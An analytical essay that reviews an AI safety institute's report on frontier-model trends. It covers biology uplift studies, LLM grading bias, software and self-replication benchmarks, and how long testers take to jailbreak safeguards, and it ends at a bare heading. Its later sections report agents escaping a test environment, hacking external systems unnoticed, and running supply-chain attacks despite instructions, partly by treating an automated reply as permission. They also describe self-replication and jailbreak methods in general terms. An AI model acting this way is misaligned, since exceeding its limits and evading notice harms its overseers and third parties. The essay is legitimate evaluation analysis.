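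The form of the test probably helps the models too. Each question comes with a list of what a correct answer must contain, and under the example instructions, the grader treats that list as exhaustive. An expert who writes three sentences may leave out a required point they know because they don't think it worth mentioning, while a model that writes 300 words is more likely to include it. Some of the gap may therefore reflect thoroughness rather than knowledge, although a novice in a laboratory would benefit from thoroughness too. The Trends Report doesn't explain how its success rates count partly correct answers, which would affect how much thoroughness raises a score.

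The models may also have been better prepared than the experts. In the method that Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe, staff tune the prompts and tools for each model on practice questions, then test it on questions they have held back. This is a good way to find out what a skilled user could get from a model. The experts in the 2024 tests knew the format of the questions, but AISI doesn't mention any comparable preparation.

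These caveats don't account for the models' whole lead of 23 percentage points, let alone their 39-point lead in troubleshooting. The results are good evidence that a leading model is more likely than one reasonably qualified scientist to give a correct written answer to a question of this kind, but poor evidence of how models compare with scientists working in their own specialism.

### How reliable the graders are

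Each model attempts the 280 questions in a set ten times, producing 2,800 answers. Human specialists can't mark that many for dozens of models, so the institute uses other language models to grade the answers. In the published example, the grader receives the question, the guidance and the answer, reasons step by step, and chooses one of four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect or no answer.

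When the institute compared an automated grader with human graders in its 2024 tests, the automated grader passed less than 1% of the answers that the humans had judged incorrect. It was much less reliable at judging which answers were partially correct. The institute measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.52 between the automated grader and human graders, and 0.8 between two human graders.

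AISI adjusted the grader further after those tests. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report a typical agreement of 0.75 to 0.90 for finished question sets, but they use a different measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which can treat confusing "correct" with "partially correct" as a smaller error than confusing "correct" with "incorrect". Comparing the two sets of figures therefore doesn't show how much the grader improved.

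The comparison with experts also requires a grader without consistent bias, which high agreement doesn't guarantee. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the institute that the Trends Report cites on this subject, separates random error from bias. If a grader is sometimes too strict and sometimes too generous, the errors have little effect on an average over hundreds of answers, but a grader that consistently favours one kind of answer shifts the average however many answers it marks.

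Their method has people and language models grade the same answers and then fits an equation to the grades. When the answers come from two models that the researcher wants to compare, the equation is

underlying score = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> × grader + *b*<sub>2</sub> × model

Here "grader" is +1 for the automated grader and −1 for a person, and "model" is +1 for one of the two models under test and −1 for the other. A series of cut-off points turns the underlying score into a grade from 1 to 10. If *b*<sub>1</sub> is negative, the automated grader is stricter than people. *b*<sub>2</sub> shows which model is better after adjusting for any difference in strictness. Further terms can test whether a grader gives higher grades to answers from its own family of models, or to longer answers.

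The fitted equation can also help explain why graders disagree. In one example, the graders agreed less often than chance would predict. When Dubois and colleagues subtracted each grader's usual strictness and recalculated the agreement, it rose substantially, so the graders had mostly ranked the answers the same way but differed in how strictly they marked them. All the data in the paper are simulated, so it shows how to look for bias but gives no error rate for the graders behind the Trends Report.

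The biases that matter most here affect models and people differently. Dubois and colleagues cite earlier studies in which automated graders preferred machine-written text to human writing, and long answers to short ones regardless of quality. Either bias would inflate the models' lead. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen checked whether graders favoured their own output and had found no sign of this by 2024.

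To erase the best model's lead over the experts in biology, the grader would have to inflate the model's score by 23 percentage points more than the experts'. If it scored the models five points too high but the experts accurately, the best model's true score would be 56% and its relative lead would shrink from 60% to 47%. If it scored everyone five points too high, the true scores would be 56% for the model and 33% for the experts, and the relative lead would grow to 70%.

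The institute would probably notice a bias of that size. When it tests a much more capable model, or one from a new family, it usually has human experts grade 50 of the model's answers per question set. If they disagree with the automated grader about one answer in ten, a sample of 50 can measure the average bias to within about nine points. That is enough to detect a 23-point bias but not to rule out a five-point one. The size of today's lead is therefore fairly reliable. The dates when models first passed the experts are less reliable, because a small bias could explain the lead of a model that has only just passed them.

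RAND has also measured automated graders on open-ended answers, and found average errors of between 9 and 25 percentage points. These are absolute errors, meaning the size of each error regardless of whether the mark was too high or too low. They don't show how far the average score moves, so they can't be compared directly with a 23-point lead. If the errors were random and independent, even 25 points per answer would move the average over 280 questions by only about one and a half points. RAND's best grader did at least as well as a small trial group of people without specialist knowledge, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

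Grading can also make models' scores too low. A correct answer may lose marks if it isn't in the grading guidance because the person who wrote the guidance didn't know it. This was a minor problem when models scored 23%, and could be a larger one at 83%.

### Evidence from other tests

The closest outside comparison is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. It asks about laboratory methods and failed experiments in virology and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Of its 279 questions, 172 need an image. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests its own model on the other 107 and gives the experts' score on them as 21.1%.

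This is less than half the 44% that the institute's experts scored on biology troubleshooting. The difference may come from harder questions or stricter marking as easily as from the experts themselves. The low expert score makes the relative score look even stranger, because a model that scored 42% on these questions would be about 100% better than the experts and still get most of them wrong. A perfect model would be 374% better.

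The same report also uses a Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, for which each expert answered a subset of questions specific to them, and its wording suggests that the virology baseline was produced in a similar way. If so, matching questions to specialists doesn't guarantee a high score, and the example of ten experts who each score 80% in their own field may overstate how well experts do. The institute could settle this for its own questions by reporting how its experts scored inside and outside their fields.

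SecureBio also assesses OpenAI's models with questions that range from general biology to practical troubleshooting of biological agents that could be used as weapons. In a report on models later than GPT-5.4, it calls their high-level reasoning strong and remains concerned that they could help "expert actors" with sophisticated planning. The institute focuses more on novices, particularly in its image test. A model that beats biologists outside their own fields could help both novices and experts, because skilled attackers also have gaps in their knowledge.

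Question sets like these soon become too easy to measure further progress. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* looked at the tests that companies describe when they release a model. Automatically graded questions with fixed answers made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI found that models soon reach top scores on such tests, and that it is unclear what this means for the actual danger. Top scores are harder to reach on the institute's open-ended questions, but models are already close to them on the troubleshooting subset.

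A PhD also trains people to do research, which short questions hardly test. OpenAI's FrontierScience benchmark has two parts, one with olympiad-style science questions and one with research tasks. In the first results, GPT-5.2 led on both, scoring 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research tasks. Newer models have probably improved on both scores, but the gap shows that a model can answer difficult questions well and still be far from doing a scientist's work. The institute acknowledges much the same under the heading about PhD-level expertise in its launch post, where it writes that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that a PhD researcher can give.

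## From good written advice to success in the laboratory

Turning knowledge into a working experiment requires writing a complete protocol, working out on a computer which materials it needs, and then doing the work by hand. The institute has fairly good evidence on written protocols but limited evidence on laboratory work. The largest published laboratory trial, run by another group, found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models.

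### Protocols and the ten-point rubric

A model can write a protocol in seconds, while an expert needs several hours. Two language models then score the protocol from 1 to 10 on the institute's feasibility rubric. Anything below five lacks an essential component, so five is only the minimum for a workable experiment. The institute first saw models produce feasible protocols in late 2024, in tests on three dual-use biology procedures, which have legitimate uses but could also help someone do harm.

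An average score above five doesn't show that most of a model's protocols would work. If a model scores 8 on half of its attempts and 3 on the other half, its average is 5.5, yet half of its protocols lack something essential. A novice might not notice the omission, though an expert probably would. The institute writes that models can now "consistently produce detailed and accurate protocols", but it doesn't give the share of attempts that scored at least five.

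In its box of milestones, the report also says that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing protocols. The captions for the question sets give the experts' scores, but the caption for the protocol chart does not, so readers can't tell how large the models' lead is or whether the experts' protocols scored at least five.

Because language models grade the protocols, the institute checked some of the protocols in a wet lab, where people handle chemicals or living material. This is the best evidence that the scores are meaningful, since a lenient grader can't make a protocol work in the lab. The institute writes in the executive summary that protocols from models "have since been proven feasible", but in the chapter it refers only to "select protocols". It does not say how many it tested, how it selected them or how many worked. If it tested five and all five worked, the true success rate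 among similar protocols could still be as low as 55%, because at that rate all five would work about 5% of the time.

If the check covered only high-scoring protocols, it can show whether the graders pass bad protocols, but not whether they fail good ones. And if trained scientists did the work, they may have filled small gaps in the instructions without noticing. The check supports the claim that models can write instructions that work in a laboratory, but it is much weaker evidence that a beginner could follow them.

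### Design work on a computer

Some experiments need materials that researchers must first design on a computer. The institute tested how well models design plasmids, small circular pieces of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. The model has to find the right DNA sequences in online databases, join them in the right order and save the result in the right format.

In the easier version of the test, the model received the database references of the sequences it needed. In the harder one, it had only general instructions and had to work out which sequences to look for. Models can now retrieve the sequences in both versions, but they still struggle to complete a whole design, for example because they join the pieces in the wrong order.

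The AI Security Institute nevertheless writes that AI might cut this work from weeks to days, mainly because agents can search many sources and use specialised software. That is plausible for a specialist who can correct the final design, but someone who can't recognise a wrong design gains much less from faster searches, because a plasmid with its parts in the wrong order is usually useless.

### What 4.7 times the odds means

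The institute also compared how well people with and without a model wrote a protocol for viral recovery, a procedure for producing a virus in the laboratory. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with a group that had only the internet.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 10% of the internet group write a feasible protocol. Their odds are 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 0.52, and converting back, 0.52 / 1.52 is about 34%. The institute doesn't publish the success rate of either group, and the size of the benefit depends heavily on it:

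| Success with internet only | Success with a model, at 4.7 times the odds | Range for 2.8 to 7.9 times the odds | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 3–7% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 24–47% | 3.4 |
| 30% | 67% | 55–77% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 82% | 74–89% | 1.6 |

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that models make success "almost five times more likely". This is close to correct only if hardly anyone in the internet group succeeded. If half of them did, their success rate couldn't even double. The article also says that the institute tested this ability in a wet lab, but the report describes laboratory checks only of selected AI-written protocols and doesn't mention checks of any protocols from the non-experts.

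The institute doesn't give the size of the study either, but the interval gives a rough idea. If it is the usual 95% interval and each protocol counts as an independent result, two equal groups would need at least about 130 protocols each to produce an interval this narrow. There could be fewer people if each wrote several protocols. A few lucky results are unlikely to explain the effect.

The institute doesn't specify whether language models also graded the non-experts' protocols. If they did, automated graders' bias toward machine-written text could explain part of the effect. It could explain the whole effect only if it lifted the scores of many infeasible protocols above the threshold.

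### A second study on paper

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found an effect of similar size, and most of its tests didn't rely on a grader's opinion. The study gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without a science background answered the multiple-choice and short written questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47, who could program, did longer tasks, usually one each. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

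Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer compared with novices who had only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, which is roughly three and a half times as high, though the abstract describes novices with models as "4.16× more accurate". On three of the four sets with an expert baseline, novices with models also outscored the experts, who had no models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. On a virology set, novices with models scored 28%, against 22% for the experts and 5% for novices with only the internet.

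Models working alone often did even better. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with access to models scored 25%. The novices must have ignored good answers, failed to get them or changed them for the worse. Even on written questions, a model's score can be a poor predictor of how well people do with its help.

The only task on which models didn't help novices was a long virology design task, where novices scored 53% with models and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If so, much of a model's help on such a task lies in finding the right source. This result is weaker than the others, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. Still, it is a reason to ask what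 the internet group in the institute's protocol study had to find unaided.

### Novices at the bench

The institute covers the last step in two sentences. It says that novices in its unpublished studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with the help of a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed.

The AI Security Institute has not published the tasks, the number of participants, the success rates or the names of the models. It also gives no result for a comparison group, so the first sentence shows only that people can succeed with a model, not that the model made success more likely. The second sentence reports a correlation, which could have other causes. Diligent people may ask more questions and also do better work, and someone whose experiment is going well has more steps left to ask about than someone who gave up early.

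In the report, AISI said it aimed to publish more of this research. On 25 November 2026, its blog index listed no post about the research. AISI may have shared the results with ministers or AI companies, but outsiders still can't assess the claim.

#### The trial with 153 novices

Researchers outside the Institute have published more. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a test protein. All of them could use the internet, and some also had a reasoning model. The study was far too small to show whether the model helped. If each group had five people and the model made no difference, chance alone would still produce four successes with the model and one without it about one time in ten.

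In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work with language models and the internet or with the internet alone. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks, which together model how scientists produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got safety training and four hours of practice with language models, but no protocols and no advice from staff. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

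The group with models could use the leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so those classifiers can't explain the result. The main measure, which the team had registered in advance, was completion of three core tasks.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
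| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The two groups differ by a single person on the main measure. There is some evidence of a benefit on the cell culture task, which involves keeping human cells alive and growing. The gap on this task is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance among all participants, but meets it among those who attended at least 35 sessions. The second comparison is less reliable because different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group, which random assignment would not correct for. Participants with models also finished this task about six days earlier.

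Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps across four of the tasks, and the group with models was ahead on all but one, the final step of molecular cloning, in which participants assembled plasmids. This exception fits the institute's design tests well. The trial gave participants the DNA sequences, so they did not need help with retrieval, which models were good at. They needed help choosing and combining the pieces, and the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

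Participants with models seem to have noticed this. Between the second and eighth weeks, they came to find the models less helpful, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle a pipette or what healthy cells look like.

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

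They therefore also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that a novice with access to AI models would be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a novice without them, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was about 86%. Active Site, the organisation behind the trial, says in its plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the results give it "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems right for these models and this group of people.

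### How all these results can be true

The 4.7 is a ratio of odds and the 1.4 is a ratio of probabilities, so the gap between them looks larger than it would on a single scale. In the cell culture task, for example, the group with models was 1.25 times as likely to succeed, but its odds of success were 1.8 times as high.

Converting the numbers doesn't remove the difference, though. From the counts of four and five completions, a simple calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 3.0 for the odds of finishing the core tasks with models, relative to the internet alone. That interval excludes an effect of 4.7 but only just includes 2.8, the bottom of the institute's interval. Taken at face value, models helped less with laboratory work than with written work.

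These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A feasible protocol is necessary for success but far from sufficient. Suppose models raise the share of novices with a feasible protocol from 10% to 34%, and one in five of those who have one can carry it out. Then 2% succeed without a model and about 7% with one, more than a threefold increase. In groups of 77, about two people would succeed without a model and five with one, a difference that a trial of this size would usually fail to detect.

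The advantage may also shrink over time. Someone with only the internet may not find a workable method in a few hours, but has a much better chance with eight weeks and unlimited attempts. Once both groups have a method, they face the same manual work.

The trial is also compatible with the institute's claim that novices "can succeed" with a model, since four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks. But five of the 76 people without models did too, so the claim is weak evidence of uplift.

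The correlation between heavier use and success is harder to compare. In the trial, people who used more tokens per session were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. The estimate was positive but very uncertain, and it covers only one task. The institute may have used harder tasks, better models or more skilled users, any of which could strengthen the relationship. The published evidence gives no good reason to assume that more time with a model leads to more success.

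The trial has its own limits as a guide to danger. Participants did not have to buy equipment or obtain materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project, so their work was easier than a real attempt. But 40% of the participants who had AI models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, so more practised users might have got more help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for the best AI systems.

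### Newer models

No published laboratory trial has yet measured how much the models of 2026 help novices, partly because such trials take months. Hong and colleagues began theirs in late June 2025 and published almost eight months later, in February 2026, by which time companies had released better models. A trial that began in spring 2026 on the same schedule would report around the end of the year.

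In a newer study for its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had PhD-level biologists write plans either with a model or with only the internet. Those with a model scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.37 for the others, although none of the plans was fully workable. This suggests that specialists benefit too, but like the institute's protocol study, the study tested only written work. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic said in August 2026 that its Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give "operational support" on others. That is a developer's description of its own product, and it does not measure how much the model would help a novice.

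The institute's most recent work in this field is on specialised biological AI tools, which scientists use to propose new proteins or other molecules. AISI published two posts about them on 26 October 2026. In one, it reports that removing dangerous data before training is an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that further training may undo the safeguard. The other is about whether coding agents can rebuild such a tool from a published description.

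*ReproBAIT* (2026), a paper on the same question, reports that agents came close to the original's performance on one of three tools, matched or exceeded it on another, and did not clearly succeed on the third. The agents had training resources and a fixed amount of time and computing power. Giving them the full original paper instead of only its abstract helped modestly on one tool but did not consistently help on the others.

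These results suggest that coding agents can now do some difficult computer-based work in biology, and that a developer can't fully control access to a tool by withholding its code. But the tests measure how well a rebuilt tool performs on data, not in a laboratory, and they don't show whether a novice could use the tool's output.

More research is likely. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that the government has committed £100 million to an independent non-profit laboratory to work on detecting biological threats and speeding up vaccines and treatments. The article does not mention trials with novices. Until someone repeats the 2025 trial with current models, the best available estimate of how those models affect laboratory work comes from systems more than a year old.

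## Autonomy: software work and the component skills of self-replication

The institute measures autonomy with software tasks because a model can attempt an entire task by itself, whereas a biology experiment still needs someone to do the laboratory work. By mid-2025 the best models succeeded 42% of the time on software tasks that take a person more than an hour, up from under 5% in late 2023. The institute also tests the skills a model would need for self-replication, or copying itself onto other computers. Scores on those tests rose from under 5% to over 60%, but this does not mean that a model had a 60% chance of copying itself.

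### Software tasks of an hour or more

The AI Security Institute sorts its software tasks into three groups by how long experts estimate a skilled person would need: 15 seconds to 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and more than an hour. According to the chart's title, models can "frequently" complete tasks in the longest group, though the best model's success rate was below half, at 42%.

The group of longest tasks has no stated upper limit on length, which makes the 42% success rate hard to interpret. Assuming success falls with length as in the example curve used earlier to explain time horizons, 42% would mean a 50% horizon of about 87 minutes if every task took two hours, and nearly six hours if every task took eight. The institute also doesn't publish the number of tasks in the group, so readers can't calculate how precise the 42% is.

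The tasks are also "well-scoped", which suggests that the model is told clearly what to produce. Programmers spend much of their working day finding out what a customer wants or which of several faults matters most, and these tasks hardly test that. The result is good evidence that models became able to finish substantial, clearly defined tasks, but it doesn't show that they could replace a programmer for an hour at a time.

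AISI's blog index of November 2026 lists no update of this result, but METR's experience suggests that models have since gone well beyond it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its expanded task suite, which includes tasks much longer than an hour, as nearly saturated.

### The SWE-bench comparison

The institute used SWE-bench, a public set of software problems, to measure how much a better scaffold improves a model's performance. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see.

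The institute compared the strongest model in a very simple scaffold with the strongest model in the best scaffold built outside the institute. According to the institute, the gap was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffold gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate". This could mean almost 40 percentage points or almost 40% of the lower score. If the simple scaffold scored 40%, the better one would have scored just under 80% on the first reading and just under 56% on the second.

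The effect was large on either reading. The institute also says that new models in simple scaffolds had historically failed to match the previous generation's best agent. Someone using an older model with a good scaffold could therefore get better results than a plain test of a new model would suggest. But the comparison somewhat favours the better scaffolds, because the institute chose the best of many and the scaffolds' developers could tune them on public problems.

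By 2025 the two lines had begun to converge. The institute gives three possible explanations without choosing between them: scaffolds may matter less for newer models, scores may be close to the benchmark's maximum, or developers may not yet have adapted their scaffolds to the latest models.

Later evidence makes the second one more likely. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the filtered version of the benchmark. OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved these 138, and the company found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests rejected working solutions for not using a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

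If nobody could solve those 82 problems honestly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score was 74.9% around August 2025 and 80.9% six months later, which left little room for a better scaffold to keep a large lead. The Trends Report doesn't specify which version of SWE-bench it refers to, but the unfiltered set contains even more faulty problems.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it checked could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which suggests that it had seen relevant material in training. For these reasons, in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark as a measure of coding ability, even though it had created the filtered version itself. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

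OpenAI recommended a successor, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in that successor, SWE-bench Pro, are broken too. None of this directly affects the 42% figure, which comes from the institute's own tasks, but it shows that faulty marking can easily make a coding score too low and that leaked answers can make it too high. Outsiders can't check the institute's tasks for either problem.

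### RepliBench

The institute's benchmark for self-replication, RepliBench, has 20 evaluations in four groups: obtaining the model's weights (its parameters), obtaining computing power, replicating onto the new computers, and persisting there. The tasks are simplified versions of what a model would have to do in the real world. In one, the model has to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

The trend line uses 11 of the 20 evaluations, and the institute gives no reason for leaving out the other nine. The best model from early 2023 scored under 5%, and two closed models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. A score on only 11 evaluations is an imprecise measure of the wider skill. If a model always solved some of them and always failed the rest, the standard error of a 60% score would be about 15 percentage points. But a rise of more than 55 points on the same 11 evaluations is far too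 large to be due to chance.

The PDF edition from the AI Security Institute also gives the highest score in each group among the five best models of the third quarter of 2025:

| Group | Highest score |
|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | 80% |
| Obtaining computing power | 84% |
| Replicating onto the new computers | 46% |
| Persisting there | 70% |

The institute concludes that models are good at the early stages and struggle at the later ones. The 46% for replication fits this conclusion, but the 70% for persistence is not much lower than the 80% for obtaining weights. If the other four models did worse at persistence, as they may have, the conclusion fits the group better than it fits the best model. The four figures may also come from different models, so they may not describe any single system.

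### Why 60% on the parts is not 60% on the whole

To copy itself, a model would have to succeed at all four stages in one attempt. If it had a 60% chance at each stage, and success at one stage did not affect the others, its chance of completing all four would be

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.6<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. Multiplying the four highest scores in the table gives about 22%. Neither number estimates the real danger, because the stages are unlikely to be independent.

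The true figure could be higher than 13% if the same conditions make every stage easy or every stage hard. Suppose the model succeeds at each stage 90% of the time under easy conditions and 30% of the time under hard ones, and half of all attempts fall into each group. Its average at each stage is still 60%, but it completes the whole chain in about 33% of attempts. An agent may also be able to retry a failed stage. One retry per stage, with the same chance of success, would raise the 13% to about 50%.

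The chance could also be lower. A test of one skill can start the model from a clean position prepared by the designers, but in a real attempt the model would inherit its own earlier mistakes. It might have run out of money or attracted attention by the last stage. In the extreme case, the attempts that succeed early are the ones that fail later, and the model never finishes even though it averages 60% at every stage. The stage scores alone are consistent with any overall success rate from 0% to 60%.

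Averaging scores within a group of tasks can also mislead. A model that scores 50% may reliably solve half the tasks and never solve the others. It would then fail that stage every time if a real attempt required one of the tasks it can't do, but if it could work around those tasks, the average would understate its ability.

Small gains at each stage compound quickly, as they do in a long cyber attack. A model with an 80% chance of passing each of four independent stages has a 41% chance of completing all four, compared with 13% if its chance at each stage is 60%. A 60% score on RepliBench is therefore less reassuring about the next generation of models than the 13% might suggest.

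### What the institute denied

In December 2025, the AI Security Institute judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions" at self-replication. This judgement was reasonable, but the institute did not measure how often a complete attempt would succeed. RepliBench doesn't test whether a model can complete the whole sequence without anyone noticing, which real self-replication would require. The institute adds that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not show that a model could copy itself, or that it would try to.

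The institute also had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to copy itself. It describes searching more than 2,700 test transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance, but it describes no similar search for attempts at self-replication, so this finding is weaker evidence than the result of a systematic search would be. The UK government made a broader claim in its press release, saying that no model in the institute's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour".

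### Evidence from 2026

The claim about ability quickly became outdated. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) covers an experiment by the American group Palisade Research that was described as the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication. The success rate of frontier models rose from 6% to 81% within a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

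Unlike RepliBench, this experiment tested a complete process, so its results don't depend on assumptions about how the parts combine. The arithmetic above makes the size of the jump less surprising. If the process had four independent and equally difficult stages, the success rate at each would have had to rise only from about 49% to 95%.

An 81% success rate in an experiment does not mean an 81% chance of success in the real world. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who builds AI systems, calls the result "more a worm with a planner attached". A worm is an ordinary computer program that spreads by itself. He describes the agent as copying a file of weights it already has. A company's closed model would first have to obtain its own weights, which the company has good reason to protect. The experiment makes the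 institute's doubts about the later stages look out of date, but not its doubts about a closed model completing the whole sequence.

The Astra models' success on Zero Energy supports the same conclusion, but nobody was monitoring that network. Remaining undetected is the part of self-replication with the least evidence.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines a related danger from agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR, a non-profit, concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). They already run on the company's computers, so they may not have to obtain weights or computing power from outside. But METR did not think they could have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation (quoted in Futurism, *Rogue's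 Gallery*).

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had hacked through systems for two months without anyone realising, and had gained access to a cluster of computers inside OpenAI. The incident shows agents obtaining computing power and avoiding notice outside a simulation, but it doesn't contradict METR's conclusion, which concerned earlier agents and a company that was actively looking for them. OpenAI called it the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", which describes an attack rather than self-replication.

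The government's broader claim about harmful behaviour is no longer true of the institute's tests. The agents in the August incident had internet access, and AISI says they misused it in a small number of runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is listed in AISI's index as the model that pursued an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain, the software that other programs depend on.

AISI then looked for similar behaviour in simulations. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The two nonzero percentages would fit 14 and three successes in 48 runs per model. If so, the difference between Astra and Sol is unlikely to be luck, but GPT-5.5's true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

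AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, and the models may have noticed that they were in a simulation. Astra often asked for permission, and when an automated reply told it to use its judgement, it sometimes treated that as approval. But it completed some attacks even after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the test to listed local systems.

These models exceeded the limits of a cyber task they were working on, which is different from copying themselves unprompted. The cases don't contradict the institute's narrower statement about spontaneous self-replication, but they make it less reassuring, because an agent might copy itself to help with its assigned task even if it had no general goal of surviving or spreading.

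The institute has also built a test of whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. The AISI index lists that work under March 2026. But the institute's published trend for self-replication ends in 2025, before most of the models in these incidents existed.

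## Safeguards measured by the hours needed to defeat them

A model's safeguards partly determine whether its dangerous skills can be misused. The institute tests safeguards by attacking them and reports how long its specialists need to defeat them. The specialists needed 10 minutes for one model and over seven hours for another released six months later. They defeated the safeguards of every system they tested.

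### What the testers measure

Developers usually combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and many add monitors, separate programs that check a conversation and block harmful answers before the user sees them. An attacker has to get past both. In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI reports that skilled testers defeated the model's own safeguards against biological misuse, but that the monitor identified the most serious cases.

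The institute's testers usually look for a universal jailbreak that gets answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. They measure how well safeguards hold up by how long experts have to work to find one. Accuracy matters because a model that agrees to help but gives useless instructions poses little threat.

A pass-or-fail test wouldn't distinguish between systems, because every system would fail. A refusal rate on a fixed set of requests is more informative. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, a clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. But a real attacker can change methods after each refusal and keep whatever works. Even an attacker who learned nothing from failure, and had an independent 8.5% chance of success on each attempt, would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.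 Measuring the hours needed to defeat a safeguard takes this persistence into account.

The number of hours also depends on who is attacking. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. Its testers have also had help that outsiders lack. For tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of its internal monitors. But many attackers can work on the same model at once, and only one of them has to succeed.

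The measured time also depends on what counts as defeating the safeguards. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a separate test in which a jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Testers with a stricter rule would need longer to defeat the same model.

Human hours also leave out work done by computers. OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing time on a single Nvidia A100 chip. As such searches become more common, expert hours will capture less of the total effort behind an attack.

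The measure covers only the time needed to find a method that works. Once someone publishes the method, other people can use it much more quickly until the developer fixes the weakness. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says they are working on better ones.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

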